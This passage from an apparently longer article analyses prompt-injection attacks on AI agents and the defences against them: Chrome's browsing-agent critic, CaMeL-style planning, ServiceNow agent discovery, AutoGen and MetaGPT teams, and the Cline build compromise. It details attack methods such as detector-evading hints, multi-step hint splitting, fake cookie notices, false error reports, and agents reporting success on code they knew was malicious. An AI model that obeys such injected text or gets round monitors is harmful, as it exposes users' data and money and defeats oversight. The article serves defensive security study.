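The AgentDojo average also hides a large loss on the Slack tasks, where completion fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent, or from 19 to 14 of the 21 tasks. Small gains in the other three settings offset it. Hu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but 200 characters may be too few for tasks that involve several messages, channels or web addresses.

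Running two models side by side also costs more. In the bug-repair test, the system cost about twice as much per task as the undefended agent.

### An attack through the hints

The attacks in that table were fixed texts aimed at an ordinary agent. Hu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own system. They gave a model the detector's instructions and had it write malicious hints of up to 100 characters, revising each one up to 100 times based on the planner's response and the detector's verdict. Of the 20 resulting hints, half were meant to make the planner add a string to a file and half to make it delete the file. Hu and colleagues then planted the hints in bug reports, along with the request to copy them that the reader obeyed every time.

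When Hu and colleagues showed the planner a single malicious hint and looked only at its next action, the planner never did what the attacker wanted. Over whole repair tasks, the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7 percent). The detector let a malicious hint through in 57 cases, so the attack worked about one time in five once it got past the detector. In the failure they describe, the hint presented the attacker's change as the solution to the reported bug. The planner first inspected the file and looked for evidence, but still made the change.

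They repeated each of the 11 successful cases five times, and none of the 55 repeats succeeded. They conclude that the successes were due to chance. But an attacker can also try repeatedly. If each malicious report had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed about 62 percent of the time.

The test also left out the most obvious improvement to the attack, which is to spread it over several steps. The limit of 100 characters applies to each hint, and the reader can send one at every step. In a repair that takes 30 steps, a hijacked reader could send up to 3,000 characters, and each hint might look harmless to the detector. Hu and colleagues did not develop this kind of attack because it would have cost too much.

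The attacker's goals in the test were also easy to recognise as unrelated to the bug. A false hint that a security check wrongly rejects valid users would look like an ordinary complaint, and a planner that acted on it might loosen the check. Typed answers have a similar problem, since a hijacked reader can use them to send the planner to the wrong lines, but it cannot use them to describe what is supposedly wrong with those lines.

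### A limit that holds and a difficulty that may not

Typed answers protect the planner by limiting the form of what the reader can tell it. No wording can turn "file 212" into an order to create a file, however many times the attacker tries and whichever model the planner uses. One of the permitted answers could still do harm, but a developer can look for such answers before releasing the agent.

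The safety of short hints relies on an observation by Hu and colleagues that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long texts, which gradually persuade the model to do what the attacker wants. They assume that an attacker will rarely find a short text that both gets past the detector and misleads the planner. They acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might defeat it.

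In tests with hints of different lengths, longer hints helped the planner complete more tasks but also gave attacks more room to succeed. The best length therefore depends on the planner's model. If models keep getting more resistant to attacks, longer hints may become safe. Hints would need to be shorter if attackers found a better way to search for short attacks, or if a company switched to a weaker planner to save money. A developer who relies on hints would have to repeat the tests after each such change, with attacks designed for the new system.

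For software repair, that may be acceptable. The planner can work on a copy of the project, and a programmer can review the proposed change before anyone uses it, which gives a second chance to catch an attack. A payment offers no such chance once the money has left. A payment also needs only a few facts, such as an order number and an amount, which fit into typed answers with little loss.

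## Chrome's browsing agent: acting on pages it has to read

An agent can pay an invoice using only a few typed facts, but it can't find a button on a web page without looking at the page. A browsing agent's planner therefore has to look at the page before nearly every action, and the page may contain text written by strangers.

Google has used its Gemini model to build a browsing agent into Chrome. The agent can fill in forms, compare pages and put together a grocery order. Google has since made it available to paying subscribers in India, on computers and Android phones, according to Kanchwala's *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (2026).

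### Why browsing is the hardest case for the strict rule

An email assistant's tools have fixed meanings, so a program can check the recipient of `send_email` before the call runs. A browsing agent mostly clicks and types, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Screen coordinates alone therefore give a policy like CaMeL's little basis for allowing or blocking a click.

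Web pages also mix content from different sources. A shop's page shows the shop's own buttons and prices beside customer reviews and an advertiser's banner, and the planner needs the buttons.

The agent also works in a browser where the user may be logged in to a bank and a mail account. Browsers normally keep sites apart with the *same-origin policy*, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. An origin is roughly a site, defined by the protocol, host name and port in a web address. The policy restricts scripts, but an agent can read one site and type what it read into another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated data theft in several products and recommended extending the policy to agents.

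Chrome's planner reads pages and proposes every click, and other components can refuse those clicks. Google did not attempt to follow the strict rule, under which no component could both see the page and click.

### A critic that never sees the page

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes the design on behalf of Chrome's security team and calls the planner "inherently vulnerable" to injection because it reads web content. Google trains the planner on known attacks and marks untrusted text with spotlighting, which tailored attacks can usually defeat.

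The main addition is a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic. Before the browser carries out each action the planner chooses, the critic checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, and can only approve or reject the action. After a rejection, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries something else. The planner can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

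Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. For each task, Chrome keeps two lists, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read pages from *read-only* origins and may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. The planner can propose a new site, but only a separate gating function can add it, and this function does not see web content either. The user can share a page with the agent, but text on that page cannot add a site to the lists.

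A variant of the critic checks each move to a new site, whether the planner chose it or the page redirected. A web address can also carry stolen data, so a fixed rule restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Unlike the full design, the first version, in December 2025, tracked only the read-writable list.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause". That wording is weaker because software first has to recognise that a step is consequential, which is harder than checking a site against a list.

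### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks the agent for a blue T-shirt, size medium, from an online shop. A customer review on the shop's site contains a hidden instruction to open the user's webmail and copy the latest message into the shop's feedback form.

1. The planner proposes opening the shop's site. The gating function finds it relevant to the request and adds it to the read-writable list.
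2. The page loads. In the full design, Chrome hides an advertisement that comes from an unrelated site. The review comes from the shop's own site, so the planner reads it. Meanwhile, a classifier scans the page for injections and can block actions based on text it flags.
3. If the classifier misses the instruction and the planner obeys it, the planner proposes opening the webmail. The critic's variant should refuse, because buying a T-shirt does not require reading mail.
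4. The planner returns to the task and proposes clicking "Add to cart". The critic approves, since this matches the request.
5. The shop wants the user to log in. Chrome asks the user for permission, then signs in without giving the model direct access to the saved password.
6. On the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to approve the purchase or complete it.

In Chrome's agent, the component that reads web pages also proposes actions, and a separate component that never sees the pages approves them. A page can still influence what the first component proposes. The approving component is hard to manipulate directly, but it can evaluate only what appears in the proposal.

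### What the critic can miss

An order can appear to match the user's request and still be wrong. Suppose a marketplace seller describes a counterfeit as an official club shirt. The user asked for an official shirt, so the planner proposes adding this one to the cart, and the critic finds no mismatch with the request. A false description is enough to cause this error, without any hidden instruction. Asking the user to confirm at the payment page may not help, because the false description appears there too.

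The critic also depends on the accuracy of the metadata. Parker says the web cannot poison the critic "directly", but it might still do so through the planner. If the planner writes the description, a hijacked planner could describe a click on "Delete account" as adding a shirt to the cart. The browser could instead report the text on the button, but the website wrote that text. Without any label, the critic would have only the click's position on the screen and could not tell what the click does.

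A related problem affects WebMCP, which lets websites offer browser agents tools to call instead of clicking. Montti (2026) reports in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* that Chrome's guidance includes a warning that attackers can manipulate agents through tools the agents trust. If a site gave the name `check_stock` to a tool that placed an order, a description of the call would look harmless.

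The site lists also do not restrict what the agent does within a permitted site. A review could contain instructions for the planner to change the delivery address saved in the user's shop account. Only the critic or a request for confirmation could then prevent the change, and an address change is a plausible part of a purchase.

Chrome's planner can try again after the critic rejects an action, whereas OpenSSH's monitor shuts down after a forbidden request. The planner still has the malicious review in its context when it receives the critic's feedback, and it could use that feedback to find a description the critic will accept. Ending the task at the first rejection would prevent this, but every mistaken rejection would also stop a purchase the user wanted.

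### What tests of browser agents have found

Google attacks its agent with automatically generated malicious sites and measures how often the attacks succeed, but Parker gives no figures. Google also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for a serious breach.

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in January and February 2026, just as Chrome's agent gained the ability to type into pages. When they asked Chrome's agent to summarise a page, it also read embedded frames from other sites, possibly because its first version did not track read-only sites. When they told the agents to follow whatever instructions a page contained, ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode obeyed and Chrome's agent refused.

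Roesner and Kohlbrenner then used Atlas to steal data from one site and send it to another. They concluded that the same theft would be possible in Chrome if an injection succeeded, but they had no injection that worked there and had not tried to develop a sophisticated one. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Chrome is secure, and it doesn't show whether the critic or the planner's training caused it. They advise users to be cautious with all these agents, and place Chrome's among the more powerful and riskier ones.

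Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured this kind of theft in other browsers. In their tests, the user first has the agent do something on a private page, such as a bank account, and then asks it to post a comment or fill in a form elsewhere. The second page contains an instruction to include the private data. Wang and colleagues used imitation websites and hand-written attacks, with 150 runs for each browser and model:

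| Browser and model | Runs in which the agent leaked the data |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 99 of 150 |
| Perplexity Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 of 150 |
| Perplexity Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 of 150 |

They did not test Chrome, and the Comet result with Gemini is weak evidence about it because Comet does not have Chrome's critic. But the attack would be difficult for such a critic to catch, because the user asked for a comment and posting one serves that goal. The critic would need to see the comment's text and know that part of it came from the bank. Chrome's site lists would not stop the data transfer either if the task legitimately involved both sites.

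Wang and colleagues modified BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, to label everything it reads with the site it came from and to ask the user before writing that data to a different site. This defence stopped every leak in their tests and made the agent only 2 to 6 percent slower. But the agent also asks about harmless transfers, such as copying a recipe's ingredients into a grocery order, and people tend to approve frequent requests without reading them.

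Other attacks in 2026 did reach Google's products. At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Zenity used instructions hidden in web pages to hijack five browser agents, including Gemini, without the user clicking anything, according to Callahan of the news site Forkast. The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but not how often Chrome's checks stop one. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) described an attack from a malicious browser extension. Hiding web pages from the critic does not stop this kind of attack, because the extension is already inside the browser.

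For some products, even basic information is missing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no published safety evaluation of Comet's agent and no documented third-party testing.

### Planning every branch before looking

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes an attempt to keep the planner away from the screen altogether. As in CaMeL, the planner writes a complete program from the user's request before anything runs. Since it does not know what the screen will show, it has to include a branch for each situation it can foresee. In simplified form, the plan for the T-shirt might begin:

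```
screen = describe_screen("What is open?")
if verify(screen, "a cookie notice is visible"):
    click(find("button to accept cookies"))
if verify(screen, "the shop's home page is open"):
    click(find("search box"))
    type("blue T-shirt")
else:
    open_site("shop.example")
```

A separate model handles `verify` and `find` queries using the screen. `verify` returns a verdict that selects a branch, and `find` returns the coordinates to click. The planner never receives these results, so text on the page cannot add a step to the plan.

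The plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. About half the steps are fallbacks that do not run.

The researchers tested this on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs and a browser. For each of three models, they first found the tasks it could solve in one attempt as a normal agent. They then had the same model act as the screen reader for a planner that could not look:

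| Model that looks at the screen | Tasks solved as a normal agent | Of these, solved with advance planning, one attempt | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The researchers report that the design retains up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts and assumes that something can identify the successful one. For purchases, the single-attempt figure of 28 percent is more relevant, because each attempt might place an order. Even that figure may understate the loss, because the researchers limited the normal agents to 15 steps. Claude solved 38 percent of OSWorld tasks under that limit, compared with a published 58 percent with 50 steps.

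The comparison is also unfair to advance planning because it leaves out tasks that only the planned version solved. Given one attempt at each of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, the small UI-TARS model solved 60 as a normal agent and 51 with advance planning. The loss was much smaller for a weak agent.

Planning is hard when the planner cannot see a site's menus. One task it failed was to browse the natural products database on drugs.com, where the right link was several pages down, under a list of drug categories. The planner tended to leave for other databases it knew from training. Better planners should guess such layouts correctly more often. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, changing the model that looked at the screen made little difference, with success over five attempts ranging from 65 to 68 percent.

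A compromise is to show the planner only the trusted parts of a page. Nikolić and colleagues do this by masking reviews, comments and advertisements. Their guarantee requires that the parts of the page are labelled correctly and that the site owner is honest. Labelling took fairly little work, since 15 to 30 rules per site covered the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. On a marketplace, however, sellers write the product descriptions, so the masks would hide much of what the planner needs to choose a shirt.

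### A fake cookie notice that selects a branch

Even when the steps are planned in advance, the page determines which of them run and where the clicks land. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* demonstrates this with a fake cookie notice placed inside an advertising banner. Nearly every browsing plan includes a step to close a cookie notice, because many websites show one. The screen reader reported the fake as a cookie notice and returned the position of its button, and the planned click opened the attacker's site.

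This is branch steering, which is more serious here than in CaMeL's plans because a click can do almost anything.

The researchers tried two defences that rely on a second model. The first compared the proposed click with the page's underlying code. It caught the fake notice in simple image advertisements, which the code labels "Advertisement", but failed when the advertiser could supply its own code and replace that label. The second had an independent model examine the screenshot. This model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate clicks, and it raised total token use to between 1.9 and 6.6 times that of a normal agent.

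A subtler attack bypassed both defences. The researchers adjusted the pixels of a banner on drugs.com until UI-TARS clicked on a link to a particular drug instead of the natural products database. UI-TARS also generated a plausible explanation that the drug was a natural product. The checking models did not flag the attack because the link was genuine and the explanation fitted the task. The researchers needed the model's internal parameters to compute the pixels, which an attacker would have for an open model like UI-TARS but not for Gemini.

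Chrome's site restrictions could block the fake cookie notice. The full design would hide a banner from an unrelated advertiser, and the critic would vet the move to the attacker's site. Chrome's critic might approve an address change that a review added to the T-shirt purchase, but a plan written in advance would stop the review from adding it. The researchers expect written plans to combine well with browser restrictions. Even together, though, the two might not stop the attack on drugs.com if the banner came from a permitted site, because the wrong link was on the site the user had asked for.

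## ServiceNow and other systems where one agent asks another to act

Google's engineers decided in advance which of Chrome's components may communicate with each other. Some office software instead connects agents as the need arises. If one agent can't finish a task with its own tools, the software finds another that can. An agent with no dangerous tools may then be able to do damage by asking another for help.

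### How a summary of one ticket exposed another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT support tickets and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents work on those records. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described an attack on these agents by its researcher Aaron Costello, who set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises support tickets, while the other can read, create and change records.

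Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As this user, Costello filed a ticket with instructions for any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, and to look for another agent if it could not do so alone. When an administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the confidential text was copied to where the user could read it. The attack worked with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email records out.

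Three default settings let the agents find each other. Both language models available to customers supported "agent discovery". Agents deployed to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team. ServiceNow also marked every newly published agent as discoverable, so its orchestrator, the program that picks an agent for each job, could choose it.

By default, the agents worked with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The access controls that stopped the ticket's author from accessing the confidential ticket therefore allowed the agents to access it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with an extra agent between the attacker and the deputy.

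According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello also described it to The Hacker News (2025) as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

AppOmni advised customers to have a person supervise every tool that changes records or sends email. It also advised against turning on a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does. It recommended dividing agents into separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one task, and monitoring what agents do. AppOmni sells a product for this monitoring.

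The summarising agent read other people's text and had no tool for changing records, so it seemed to satisfy the strict rule, but it could get the other agent to change them. To apply the rule, a designer therefore has to count both an agent's own tools and everything other agents will do at its request, including agents it can reach only through another agent.

### False error reports in AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT

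Eight months earlier, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) had described attacks on three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. In a typical team, an orchestrator assigns work to agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code.

The user asks only to see the contents of a file or web page. In the simplest attack, the file contains a false error message saying that the file can be opened only by running it as a program, followed by code that gives the attacker control of the computer. The file-reading agent returns this text to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treats it as a report that the first attempt failed and tells the code-running agent to run the file.

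The next table shows how often a web page got a team to download and run such a file. Each figure covers three versions of the error message and two wordings of the user's request, with ten runs of each combination.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
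| AutoGen, fixed order of agents | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

A screenshot of the page, with no machine-readable text, also worked in up to 65 percent of runs. Older injection templates succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. When the user directly asked for the harmful program, GPT-4o never ran it and GPT-4o-mini ran it 6 percent of the time. The two Gemini models complied in about 40 percent of runs, so their results are weaker evidence of the effect of a false report.

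Triedman and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing data, such as file contents, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent to call next, and a good one tries another route when the first fails. The older injections were instructions to an agent to abandon the user's request, whereas the false error seems to help with that request and reaches the orchestrator as a report from one of its own agents.

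Refusals by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote one, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added warnings to it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the code to be run.

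### What later tests add

These models are now old, so the percentages don't show how a current system would perform. Four months later, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found a similar weakness in a wider range of models. They tested 18 models with a document containing a planted command to install malware. When a single agent read the document and had access to the command line, 15 of the models ran the command at least once. When the work was divided between a reading agent and a command-line agent, all 18 did.

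The 100 percent figure is less striking than it sounds because it counts models, and a model counted as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. The second agent's only job was also to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it had little reason to question them. Still, the three models that had resisted as single agents failed once the same work was divided, and a designer would want dividing the work to have the opposite effect.

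Recent evidence suggests that better resistance to obvious injections may not solve the problem. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents and ran five current models on them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, and in at most 1 percent when the researchers removed the hazard described in the incident report as the cause. All five did more harm in cases without an attacker than in prompt injection cases. Typically the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a set of tests that wiped a live database. A false error report also looks like an ordinary part of the job. However, the study did not repeat Triedman and colleagues' experiments, so it does not measure how often current agent teams would fall for such a report.

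### How a read-only request becomes a payment

A team can also lose track of what the user allowed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, illustrate this with an invoice:

1. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
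4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent, but not the fact that the user allowed only reading.
5. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool pays.
6. The payment service can confirm which agent called it, but cannot tell that the payment began with a stranger's email.

The limit disappears at step 4 because it was implied by the word "summarise" in the user's request, and no program recorded it. The finance agent receives an instruction to pay, which is normal for a finance agent.

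Common permission systems don't fill this gap. OAuth, a standard many services use to let a program act on a user's account, can record that the program may read files, but its basic permissions don't record the task, the allowed recipients, or that the permission should end with the task.

Surapani and colleagues suggest attaching an *authorisation envelope* to the task. This is a structured record of the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time allowed, and how many times agents may hand the work on. For the invoice summary, it would permit only reading the invoices. The payment service would require the envelope with every request and would refuse the finance agent's request, however it was worded. The check has to run outside the models, and the agents must not be able to edit the envelope.

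The ServiceNow case shows why passing on the user's identity isn't enough. The agents acted under the administrator's identity, and the administrator was allowed to read and change both tickets. But the task required access to only one ticket, and it didn't require any of the changes to that ticket that its author had requested. The envelope has to describe what the task requires, which is usually much less than the user's account permits.

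Someone has to write that description, but people give agents vague instructions. "Triage these tickets" might or might not include closing duplicates. A model could turn the request into an envelope before any agent reads untrusted text, much as CaMeL's planner writes its program. An envelope that is too narrow makes the agent fail or ask the user, while one that is too broad leaves room for an attack. Permissions also become outdated during a task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call may be valid as the first step but not as the fiftieth, after several hand-overs.

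### Delegation that can only reduce powers

The envelope protects the payment tool only if no agent can widen it on the way. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that recalculates the permissions at every hand-over. Each agent has a scope made up of the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions that are forbidden (*X*). If an agent with scope 1 calls an agent whose role has scope 2, the called agent gets

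(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

When one agent calls another, the called agent may do only what both agents' scopes permit, and it is bound by the prohibitions of both. For example, if an orchestrator that may only read invoices calls a finance agent whose role allows it to read and pay them, the finance agent may only read them during that call. If the finance agent then calls a third agent, that agent cannot pay them either.

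Scopes also come with budgets, such as limits on irreversible actions or computing costs. Whatever the caller has already spent counts against the agent it calls, so handing over the work doesn't reset the budget. The permitted resources and remaining budget can only shrink or stay the same at each hand-over, so an agent can never reach more than its caller. Muruaga proves this by induction over the hand-overs. The last agent may still be as powerful as the first if every role has the same broad scope.

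Like Nash and Poland's rule for invoices, the forbidden combinations depend on what has already happened. Reading a confidential document and sending an external message may each be allowed, but not in the same session. The system also forbids some longer sequences, such as copying the document to another file before sending it.

Muruaga tested these checks on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results don't depend on whether the model resists injection. The checks stopped every attack that sent out data or money. Without them, these attacks had succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the setting. They also reduced the success rate from 38.6 to 4.0 percent for destructive attacks and from 90.5 to 12.1 percent for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still worked,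 the attack required the same type of action as the user's task.

A separate test measured how often an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task across 949 pairings of a task with an attack:

| AgentDojo setting | No checks | Checks, with simulated human approval | Checks, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
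| Slack | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Overall, the loss from the checks was 8.6 percentage points with approvals and 13.9 without. This is smaller than in the reruns of CaMeL, though the models differ and Muruaga's checks are less strict. The checks cover the type of action and the resource but not the details of the call, so a payment to the wrong account can pass if the task includes a payment. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the checks stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60 percent of the 510 attacks meant to do harm directly, because a single permitted action was enough. The checks also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 40 percent of the attempted data thefts succeeded.

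AgentDojo has only one agent, so these figures don't measure delegation. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scenarios of his own, with chains of two to eight hand-overs, and the system made the right decision in all of them. This shows that the program calculates the scopes correctly, but it doesn't show how much useful work a real team could still do within them.

### Fixing who may call whom

A simpler remedy is to decide in advance which agents may call which, for example by separating them into teams, as AppOmni advises. The designer can draw the agents as points and the permitted calls as arrows, then follow the arrows from every agent that reads untrusted text. If they lead to an agent that can make payments or delete data, the designer has to remove an arrow or restrict what can pass along it. Checking only direct calls is not enough, because an agent that may call only a harmless scheduler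 can still reach the payment agent if the scheduler can.

Triedman and colleagues' results show that running agents in a fixed order isn't enough to protect a multi-agent system. One of the AutoGen set-ups called its agents in an order that no web page could change. The attack still worked 60 to 100 percent of the time, because the code-running agent was always called and could see what the earlier agents had reported.

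Blocking calls between agents also removes the benefit of discovery, which lets a team of agents handle a job nobody planned for. If ServiceNow's summarising agent cannot call the record agent, an administrator who wants a wrongly filed ticket corrected has to ask the record agent directly.

A company can draw this map only for agents it controls. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can lead to failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

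### Labelling messages, and rules about whole paths

If free text has to pass between agents, a label can record where it came from. The software around the agents has to attach this label, ideally with a cryptographic signature, because the label is useful only if the sender can't choose it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents fill in their own sender field, an injection can make a malicious message appear to come from a trusted agent.

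Even a genuine signature proves only which agent sent the message. In the ServiceNow attack, the request for help came from the summarising agent, but the ticket's author had written the instruction that prompted it. A label meant to stop such a request has to stay attached to the text from its source through every agent that handles it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that does this for whole chains of calls. It uses mandatory access control, meaning it enforces rules that the programs it supervises cannot change. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and database, for example as trusted or unverified, and records who has passed information to whom during a task. Before a tool runs, an ordinary program checks the path that led to it against the rules.

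The SEAgent paper gives the example of a household system with a web-search agent from an outside developer and an agent that controls the door lock. Hidden instructions make the search agent ask the other agents to unlock the front door, and the lock agent unlocks it. SEAgent blocks this with a rule that forbids any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, regardless of how many trusted agents are in between.

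SEAgent reduced attack success from 39.1 percent to zero on AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded on an extended version of InjecAgent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on another benchmark, API-Bank, where the share of correct tool calls rose from 70.3 to 74.7 percent on tasks with one tool, fell from 79.3 to 71.3 percent with two, and rose from 63.4 to 67.9 percent with three or more. These figures don't measure how the rules would affect an assistant that pays bills. One rule blocks any write of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unverified outside content, so it would block paying a bill that arrived by email.

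The evidence on teams of agents is more limited. The door-lock attack is a case study without success rates. In tests with teams, SEAgent achieved 74.2 percent of users' goals in planning trips, compared with 72.0 percent for an ordinary system, and 63.1 percent in handling mortgages, compared with 52.5 percent. But Ji and colleagues switched off the access rules for these tests because a language model was simulating the tools, so the results can't show how often the rules would stop legitimate cooperation.

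SEAgent also allows any action that no rule forbids, whereas Muruaga's system refuses an action if its authority is missing or unclear. A wrong label in SEAgent can therefore let through an action that a rule should have caught. For example, the rule against outside content applies only to tools labelled "external", and a company might reasonably label its own ticket database "local", even though any employee can write in it. When a rule requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently, so one careless click can remove the protection for that path.

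### When a strong agent acts for a weak one

If delegation could only reduce powers, OpenSSH's split would not work, because the exposed process has to ask the monitor for signatures it cannot make itself. This is safe because the monitor accepts only a short list of requests. Muruaga's rule would stop an invoice reader with no payment power from ever causing a payment by calling the finance agent. That is right if the user wanted a summary, but if the user wanted the bills paid, the reader needs a similar exception. It could submit an order number, and an ordinary program could decide whether that order is due for payment. The duties would stay separate because the reader could start a payment but not choose its terms. Letting the reader send the finance agent a paragraph explaining what to pay would end that separation.

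Alternatively, the planner can call the reader and give it fewer powers, for example by passing it an email to read without giving it the payment tool. But the reader's answer then returns to a planner that still has all its powers. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the orchestrator called the file-reading agent, and the false error came back in the reply. Narrowing powers at each call doesn't restrict that reply. If the user's task allows the orchestrator to have code run, the reply can still lead it to have the wrong code run. The reply therefore needs its own restriction, such as a typed answer, a fixed error code like those in *AgentSys*, or a label that blocks sensitive actions based on it.

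## Coding agents in build systems: the Cline incident and GitHub's separate jobs

One program can influence another without sending it a message, by changing a file that the other later uses. In February 2026, this kind of influence probably helped an intruder publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The model that read strangers' bug reports was not part of the process that published new versions, but both used the same store of files.

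Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, typically a bug report. GitHub Actions, an automation service, can run jobs whenever someone opens an issue or at set times. The developers used it to sort new issues and to publish a test version of Cline every night.

### From a bug report to the release process

In the sorting job, Anthropic's model Claude read each new issue and drafted a first response. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt and that the model could run commands on the machine. Each time Khan planted a command in an issue title on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 ran it.

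According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job could read the project's code and write on issues, but it could not change the code and had no publishing credentials. However, GitHub gave it access to the project's cache, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download the same libraries each time. The nightly release job loaded libraries from this cache and did have publishing credentials. Anyone who controlled the sorting model could leave altered files in the cache, and the release job would later run them. In Clark and Wilson's terms, the release job treated the cache as constrained data, although an uncertified program could write to it.

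The nightly credentials also gave the same publishing access as the ones for the main product. Two stores for editor extensions issue publishing tokens per publisher, not per product. Cline also published the nightly and main versions of its command-line tool as the same package on npm, a registry of JavaScript software. Cline told Khan that its main release process required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a stolen token could bypass that process.

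### What happened, and how many people it affected

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the sorting job |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then gets no substantive reply to several further messages |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the sorting job within 30 minutes |
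| February 10 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working publishing credentials |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| February 17 | Someone uses an old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |

Cline had deleted the wrong token. Its staff then checked a management page on npm, which showed no active tokens but did not cover the exposed one. As at Citibank, they relied on a screen that didn't show the problem. Trying to use the exposed token would have revealed that it still worked.

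Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous version only in an added script that installed OpenClaw, the local agent described earlier. The editor extensions were unaffected. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later. By then, the altered version had about 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). The number of people affected is unknown, because build servers also download packages, sometimes repeatedly.

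Cline called the added software, OpenClaw, benign, but Likhith considered it dangerous because it can run in the background with access to the user's files and command line. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the impact low, partly because the installation did not start that background service. But the intruder could have published malicious code instead, so the mild outcome does not show that the safeguards worked.

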